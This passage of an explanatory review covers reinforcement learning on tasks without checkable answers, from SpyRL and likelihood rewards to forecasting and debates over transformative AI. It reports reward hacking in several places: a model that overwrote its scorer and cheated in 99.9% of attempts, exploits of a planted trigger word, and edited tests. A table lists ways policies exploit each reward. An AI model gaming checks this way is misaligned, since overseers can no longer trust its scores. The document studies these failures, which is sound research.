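Here m is the number of votes against the spy, c is the average number against the other four players, and β and λ are weights. With both weights set to 1, if the spy gets three votes and one innocent player gets two, the rewards are −2.5 for the spy, −0.875 for that innocent player, and 1.125 for each of the other three. The rewards always sum to zero, so a player gains only by looking better informed than the others. The spy has a harder job, so the program compares each reward with the usual reward for that role. In the mathematics version, training with this step raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 41.4% to 50.4%. Without it, accuracy fell to 37.5%.

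SpyRL also improved writing. Ten PhD students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They ranked the trained policy's story above the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. Each student judged different prompts, so how far readers agree is unknown. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on rubric rewards with GPT-4o as the judge. SpyRL's stories were about even with that policy's, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons on the two sets, and SpyRL saved roughly $900 in judging costs.

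In SpyRL, only the voters' reward is checkable. The writers' reward consists of votes, which are a trained model's judgments, and the paper's pseudocode labels it non-verifiable. The voters are therefore another co-trained judge, corrected by the spy's known identity instead of by experts' answers. This correction matters, because accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 68.2% to 79.5% when the voters kept learning, but only to 72.3% when they were frozen.

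Unlike adversarial learning from demonstrations, this game doesn't pull the policy towards human level, because the policy isn't trained to match anyone's work. The game's weakness is that the spy's identity shows only who lacked information. Once every voter can spot the spy, the other four players earn the same reward, even if one of them writes far better. The votes must reflect more than missing information, because the stories improved most in novelty and emotion, but nothing in the game guarantees that voters will keep rewarding those qualities.

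*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) converts open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. The policy receives a prompt with two responses and must pick the one labelled as preferred. A program can check the choice, but the label is itself a preference judgment, and the policy is trained to judge responses rather than write them.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

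Many open-ended questions already have a good written answer. A new answer is unlikely to match it word for word, but a program can calculate the probability that the policy assigns to the written answer. Developers can then reward reasoning that raises this probability.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, present a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, z, and the program then inserts the reference answer, y*, in place of the policy's own:

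reward = p(y* | question, z)

Suppose the right answer is 6, and after some reasoning the policy would write "6" 30% of the time. A checker would give a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which keeps the same average but removes the randomness from sampling the answer. The averages match only if a single wording is correct. If "1.6" and "8/5" are both right, VeriFree gives credit for only one of them.

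The method breaks down on long answers. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability below one in a billion, and good and bad reasoning both earn practically nothing. Logarithms solve this by turning the product into a sum. The reward can then be the gain in log-probability:

gain = log p(y* | question, z) − log p(y* | question)

If the reasoning raises the probability of each token in a 200-token answer from 90% to 91%, the answer's log-probability rises by about 2.2 nats, which makes the answer nine times as probable. *RLP* (2025) rewards the same kind of gain during a model's initial training, when a short thought makes the next token of ordinary text more predictable. *GeneralThinker* (2026) rewards the answer's log-probability with the reasoning, and doesn't subtract its log-probability without the reasoning. Within a GRPO group this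 makes no difference, because the subtracted term is the same for every attempt and cancels out.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so that one unexpected synonym can't ruin the score. It also subtracts the score the answer gets when the model doesn't reason first. A Qwen policy trained this way averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for one trained with a rule-based checker and 52.0% for one trained with a learned judge. With Llama, the lead over the rule-based checker was larger, 42.3% to 38.5%. These benchmarks ask for short, definite answers, so the results provide little evidence about essays.

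Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested two models with 3 billion parameters on long answers, including written proofs. VeriFree's reward brought no improvement on the proofs. The log-probability reward made the reference answers about as probable as plain imitation did. The models also nearly stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and forcing it to stay long made performance worse. The researchers note that JEPO, a related method from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), beat imitation on long answers after about ten times as much training.

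This approach has worked better for stories. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trained a policy to plan the next chapter of a novel from a summary of the story and a short synopsis. A frozen copy of the model then measured how much the plan reduced its perplexity, or average uncertainty about each token, on the novelist's actual chapter. A reduction of 2% earned full reward. The plans initially made the real chapter slightly harder to predict, but once the policy had trained on 22 books, human readers preferred the resulting chapters on almost every quality. The frozen model couldn't learn the chapters, so only a better plan could raise the reward. Kwiatkowski's policies could learn the reference answers directly, which may be why they dropped the reasoning.

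The policy should not be able to edit the text whose probability it is rewarded for raising. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward included a bonus for how probable the policy's own response was. The responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, because repetition is easy to predict, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. A fixed reference answer prevents this, but the reward is then highest for matching the reference, so a better answer gets no extra reward.

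### Waiting for the outcome

A forecast can't be checked on the day someone makes it, but later events settle it. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is q, the average score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the part of the expected penalty that comes from chance. The other part is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability, so the best strategy is to report that probability. As in Go, persuasive writing can't change the result.

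In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched the web, read pages and consulted financial data before giving a probability, and its reward came from the Brier score. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 at about 5% of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. Both results use a variant called soft-Brier, which may not be comparable with the plain Brier score, on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

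Afifi and colleagues avoided a long wait for outcomes by using questions that had already resolved. But a web page written after the event could give away the answer, and a policy rewarded for finding such pages would learn to look up answers instead of forecasting. The researchers therefore limited searches to information published before each question's cutoff.

Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't filter out chance. Suppose an event has a 70% probability, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but on a single question the difference is either 0.07 in the first forecaster's favor or 0.13 against. It takes about 340 similar questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error, so a lead of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be luck.

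*AlphaBet* (2026) gets more training out of each event by scoring forecasts made on several earlier dates against the same outcome. The same chance outcome affects all of these scores, so five forecasts of one event provide less information than forecasts of five events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that enough passes over the same questions can make forecasts drift towards 0% or 100%, presumably because a policy that has memorised an outcome scores best with an extreme forecast. Afifi and colleagues made only one pass.

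Forecasts on questions like these also rarely affect the event, so a program can score eight different forecasts against one outcome, giving GRPO the several scored answers per question that it needs. Most other work lacks this advantage. To compare eight pricing plans by their sales, a company would have to try all eight on similar customers, and a rival's discount might still affect sales more than the plan did. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run needed about a million graded answers. If each had required a real trial costing $10, the trials would have cost $10 million, and most laboratory experiments and clinical trials cost far more than $10 each.

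It is also hard to tell which decisions deserve credit for the result. A research project may involve hundreds of choices over a year and produce one result. AlphaGo's training averaged out errors in assigning credit over millions of games, but no laboratory can run enough year-long projects to do the same.

Developers can run fewer real trials by training a judge to predict outcomes, as with AlphaGo's value network and Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion judge. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest a model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, including the reward. New outcomes would correct the judge much more slowly than in Go, so a policy would have longer to exploit each mistake.

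### Checkers make mistakes too

A reward computed by a program is only as accurate as the program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. Programs that compare responses with a reference answer err mostly by rejecting correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation.

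Test suites for code more often accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems in 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It had picked problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

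Even a formal proof checker like Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a mistranslation of the original problem.

Random mistakes do surprisingly little damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a theory in which they scale the speed of learning by:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7 (the 80% of right answers it accepts minus the 10% of wrong ones), so the policy should learn at about 70% of the normal speed. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. In one experiment, a Qwen policy trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed.

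Mistakes that a policy can trigger are much worse. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The survey's evidence is narrow, since 44 of its 46 training studies used a Qwen model, but it is consistent with what Wang, Hao and colleagues found when they planted flaws in a judge.

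A policy may also be able to alter the checker. When researchers let a small model, Phi-4-mini, overwrite the program that scored its code, it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Cheating can also distort measurements of a model's ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In June 2026 it put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

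Developers can read a checker's code and repair its faults. One group in Gupta and Joshi's review cut exploits by tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their success rate. Another repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. A learned judge's faults are spread across billions of weights, so developers usually find them only after a policy has exploited them.

### How hard the reward is to exploit

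Tasks with and without a checker can be ranked together by how hard it is to raise the reward without doing the task well. The ranking below is approximate because no study has compared all of these rewards.

| Reward | How a policy can exploit it |
|---|---|
| Winner of a Go game | no known way to fool the scoring |
| Proof accepted by Lean | prove a statement that doesn't match the intended problem |
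| Resolved forecast | find information published after the cutoff |
| Match with a reference answer | reach the right answer by faulty reasoning |
| Tests for code | pass incomplete tests, or edit them |
| Votes in SpyRL | write whatever the voters find least suspicious |
| Rubric marked by a judge | pad the answer, or meet half of a criterion |
| One overall rating from a judge | use any feature that the judge overrates |

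Go is at the top of the scale because its rules define the whole task and the policy can't change them. KataGo's weakness against ring-shaped attacks was a flaw in its play, not in the scoring. Other tasks can move along the scale. A coding task moves up when its tests improve and down if the policy can edit them. A more capable policy can also move a task down, because it may find exploits that a weaker one never produced.

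In research, medicine and business, the rewards that are hardest to exploit often take the longest to observe. A replicated experiment or a patient's recovery is much harder to fake than a high score from a learned judge, but it may take months to observe. A judge can grade thousands of answers in that time.

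## Does transformative AI need reinforcement learning on unverifiable tasks?

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the work it would have to do offers no quick, reliable reward. Developers already use learned judges to train assistants to be helpful and polite. The disagreement is over whether, to build transformative AI, they must also find a reward that can train models to do open-ended work at expert level and beyond.

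One argument that transformative AI doesn't need reinforcement learning on unverifiable tasks is that AI research can be checked well enough to automate, and automated researchers could then solve the remaining problems. Another is that skills learned on mathematics and code carry over to other work. People who doubt both arguments expect progress to stall at choosing problems, planning over months and managing people, because no program can check whether someone has done these things well.

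### Automating AI research first

Many experiments in AI research have a quick automatic test. A researcher who changes a training program can run it and see whether the code works, how much computing it uses, and whether the model's prediction error (the loss) falls. As long as a policy can't tamper with these measurements, it can train against them for a long time. If AI became better than people at this work, it could speed up the development of its successors.

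Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so in their model algorithms can improve faster and faster even if AI gets no better at law, management or writing.

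Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow acceleration might turn into a broad one. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. A model built on that algorithm might learn unverifiable work from experience, as people do, without developers ever needing a good judge of business plans. They present this as a possibility and think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident about the first step. They report that in May 2026 he predicted a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

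The argument is weakest where checkable and uncheckable research depend on each other. Suppose a training run has two necessary processes that each use half of its compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by 90% reduces the total to 55% of what it was. Cutting it to zero reduces the total to 50%, and no further gain is possible. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, which takes far more resources to check.

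### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computing. In the simplest version of their model, this requires:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third term 6.5. The second term must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

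For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient than they would have been, which adds roughly another point to the next model's score. If a point raises productivity by only 9%, the next model gains just over half a point from the loop, and the effect shrinks with each model.

The best available estimate is that each point makes researchers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 15% a point, that increase would have made researchers about nine times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a 2026 survey, which works out to 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

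Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much lower figure in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He guessed that coding models were speeding up progress by 15 to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Even if models had gained only eight of the 16 points by then, a 20% speed-up would be about 2% per point. The two figures measure different things, since an engineer can write code four times as fast and still wait days for an experiment to finish.

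So the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself, but it may be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for the second term, but they expect it to rise. Their calculation treats capability as a single number, so it can't show whether the remaining obstacle is the uncheckable part of research or something else, such as too little computing for experiments.

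### Who decides what to try next

Anthropic describes the limits of AI in its own research much as the skeptics do. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but "large performance gaps persist" when it has to choose goals.

Anthropic set Claude-based agents to work on weak-to-strong generalization, the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. According to the online notes *Anthropic recursive self-improvement*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over to production-scale models. The agents had scored well on the test without finding a useful method, much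 as a policy can score well by exploiting a rubric without doing the task well.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment itself. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a bad next step, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the two choices. According to *Anthropic recursive self-improvement*, this judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the results are informative about the improvement between models but not about how Claude compares with people.

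Success rates in ordinary use have risen too. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved under 20% of open-ended problems in September 2025 and 76% in May 2026. But a language model judged whether Claude had succeeded, so these figures are a learned judge's ratings of unverifiable work, though presumably nobody was training Claude to raise this particular score.

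### Two papers that their graders rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had people grade an AI agent's research. They gave the agent the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One asked how the personas of language models are structured and how far they can be controlled. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. For each question, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

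The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The original authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the mistakes were in decisions that no program was checking. The agent working on personas had set aside about 42 hours to explore approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and discarded them all within 14 hours. It then spent the rest of the project writing a paper arguing that no such approach would work, an inference one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

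The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a better design.

Kirgis and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because a model that reliably recognized good research could provide the reward for training a better researcher. They can't tell whether their reviewer model can do so, because both papers it reviewed were bad, and a model that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A reviewer used as a reward would also have to stay accurate while a policy trained against it, which the judges in earlier experiments failed to do.

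Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts, and some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers disclose this, and they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, which produced most of the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models. The study shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but it doesn't compare them with human researchers given the same six days.

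It also only partly weakens the argument about automating research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research of this kind and how much comes from steadily improving results on well-defined measurements. If those steady improvements are enough, agents with poor judgment could still speed up progress a great deal.

### The case for transfer

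Amodei told Patel that he was 90% sure AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He was very confident about tasks with a checker, and expected AI to handle programming from start to finish within a year or two. His remaining doubt concerned tasks without one, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was almost certain AI would succeed at these too, because "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

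Amodei reasons from the history of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and its skill at predicting that text didn't carry over well to other kinds. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and the model could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He expects skills to generalize once the range of tasks is wide enough.

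This argument still allows for judges. Amodei's list of what matters in training includes an objective function that can keep improving a model as developers scale it up, and his examples include both objective rewards, like those used for mathematics, and more subjective ones, like RLHF. On his view, developers could use both, and transfer would make up for what the subjective rewards can't teach.

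*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei about generalization, but notes that models do somewhat less well on tasks unlike those they trained on. It adds that more work is checkable than people assume, because an uncheckable task may have many checkable parts. Planning a Mars mission, for instance, involves many calculations about fuel and orbits that can be checked, although checking them all doesn't settle whether the mission is worth flying.

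Patel replied that if models really generalized, Amodei wouldn't need to distinguish tasks that have a checker from tasks that lack one. People get good at both. Amodei conceded that models might master the checkable tasks and carry over much of that skill without fully mastering the rest.

### Testing transfer on a small model

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how far skill carries over. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and varied only the prompts and the reward. Some copies trained on competition mathematics with a checker. Others trained on questions from many subjects, and a small model compared their final answers to an answer key. Others trained on ordinary chat requests with a preference model. Two more used the preference model on the mathematics and the many-subject questions.

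They then tested every copy on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval) and two sets of open-ended requests graded by a language model (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard).

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, answer key | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
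| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, preference model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Reinforcement learning on only checkable mathematics greatly improved the open-ended scores, producing 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Imitating 5,000 worked mathematics solutions hardly changed either score, so the improvement depended on reinforcement learning and not just on the subject matter.

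Some of this improvement is probably less impressive than it looks. The starting model was a base model, not yet trained to answer requests, so almost any reward for finishing an answer properly might have helped. Mathematics training also raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming, which suggests that the training brought out a general habit. The main comparison has no run with random rewards to measure how much of the improvement came from that habit, and Qwen models are the ones that improved with random rewards in the *Spurious Rewards* experiments.

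More important for Amodei's argument, the gains at this model size did not grow with more checkable questions or a wider range of subjects. Other researchers had trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same starting model on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, no better than the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Both scored far below the model trained on a few thousand chat prompts with a preference model.

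Transfer from chat to mathematics was almost complete. The copy trained on chat was trained without an answer key, yet its mathematics score was within a point of the score of the copy trained on mathematics. It did worse on the hardest competition problems, scoring 11.7% on recent AIME papers compared with the other copy's 14.3%.

A preference model and a language-model grader may both favor answers that people wouldn't, which would inflate the chat-trained copy's score. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash regrade the answers, that copy's lead over the mathematics-trained one on Arena-Hard shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. The lead was still well outside the margin of error, and the copies' ranking didn't change.

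Training on checkable tasks can also damage open-ended skill. When the researchers gave the chat-trained copy a second stage of training on mathematics with a checker, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. A second stage on questions from many subjects lowered the scores only slightly, to 60.4 and 78.7. In another example, Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing policy rewrote whole programs when trained on tests alone.

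Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters. Both models are much smaller than those of leading companies, and all the tasks were single requests, which test only an easy form of the transfer that Amodei's argument depends on. A model that gives more helpful answers about holiday plans may be no better at deciding which experiment to run next.

### Learning on the job

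Patel's doubts go beyond the lack of a checker, because he thinks current models are missing an ability that people rely on in nearly every job. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he disputes the claim that today's models would transform the economy more than the internet did even if AI progress stopped. After spending over a hundred hours building tools around language models for his show, he concluded that it is hard to get ordinary, humanlike work out of them.

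He explained to Amodei that a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he couldn't help it improve over several months, as he could with an employee. His video editors learn what he and the audience like, and after six months much of their value comes from that knowledge.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) uses this to object to how companies now train models. Companies pay for simulated software in which models practice skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, teaching them these skills beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, the people who expect humanlike AI within a few years are wrong.

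Amodei answered that the purpose of such practice is to make skills generalize, and that companies don't need to cover every skill. He also thinks models already learn on the job in a limited way, from the text in their context window. A person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens, and a programming agent can learn a company's code by reading it. Patel pointed out that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know, whereas few managers have a similar record for their staff.

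The case that transformative AI needs reinforcement learning on unverifiable tasks combines two claims. The first, which the rejected papers and Patel's experience both support, is that unverifiable work will hold everything else back. The second is that the solution is to train models on judges' scores or some other reward for such work. Patel doesn't argue for the second claim, and his own diagnosis suggests a different solution, a model that can learn from months of corrections and consequences. Such a model might become a good editor without first being trained on a judge's scores.

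People could also keep supplying the judgment themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures Anthropic has sketched. In the one Anthropic considers most likely, people keep control of the direction while AI does most of the work, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. That might well count as transformative, even though no model would need good judgment of its own.

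Transformative AI does require the human share of the work to be very small. If one-tenth of a company's work needs a person and AI does the rest instantly, the company gets at most ten times as much done. To get a hundred times as much done, it could leave people only 1% of the work. The Decoder reports that checking Claude's code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A model with poor judgment makes this worse, because somebody has to read all its output to find the parts worth keeping.

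### Timelines, and what would change them

If checkable research is enough, AI could become transformative soon and with little warning. Clark gives better than even odds that an AI will build its own successor before 2029. Forecasters in a 2025 METR study were more cautious about a related question, whether growth in effective computing, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median chance was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. It would be evidence against this route if the productivity gain per index point stayed well below 15% even after AI did nearly all the engineering, or if agents kept setting records on well-defined measurements while research papers' original authors kept rejecting the agents' answers.

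Amodei's view also implies short timelines. In February 2026 he thought the "country of geniuses" was about as likely as not to arrive within one to three years. He would be wrong about transfer if models kept improving at mathematics and code but experts saw no improvement in blind comparisons of the models' plans and research proposals. The plateau in Yin and colleagues' experiment is an early sign of this in small models. A larger model that trained on a much wider range of checkable tasks without plateauing would be good evidence for Amodei's view.

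If open-ended work does need its own reward, the timeline for transformative AI depends on when someone finds one that stays reliable during training, and no trend in computing or benchmark scores predicts that. Progress in mathematics and programming would continue in the meantime, and might be very fast. The clearest evidence against this view would be a model trained by reinforcement learning with only automatic checkers, if leading professionals preferred its research plans or strategies to their own. Current commercial models can't provide this evidence because companies don't publish the mix of rewards they use to train them.
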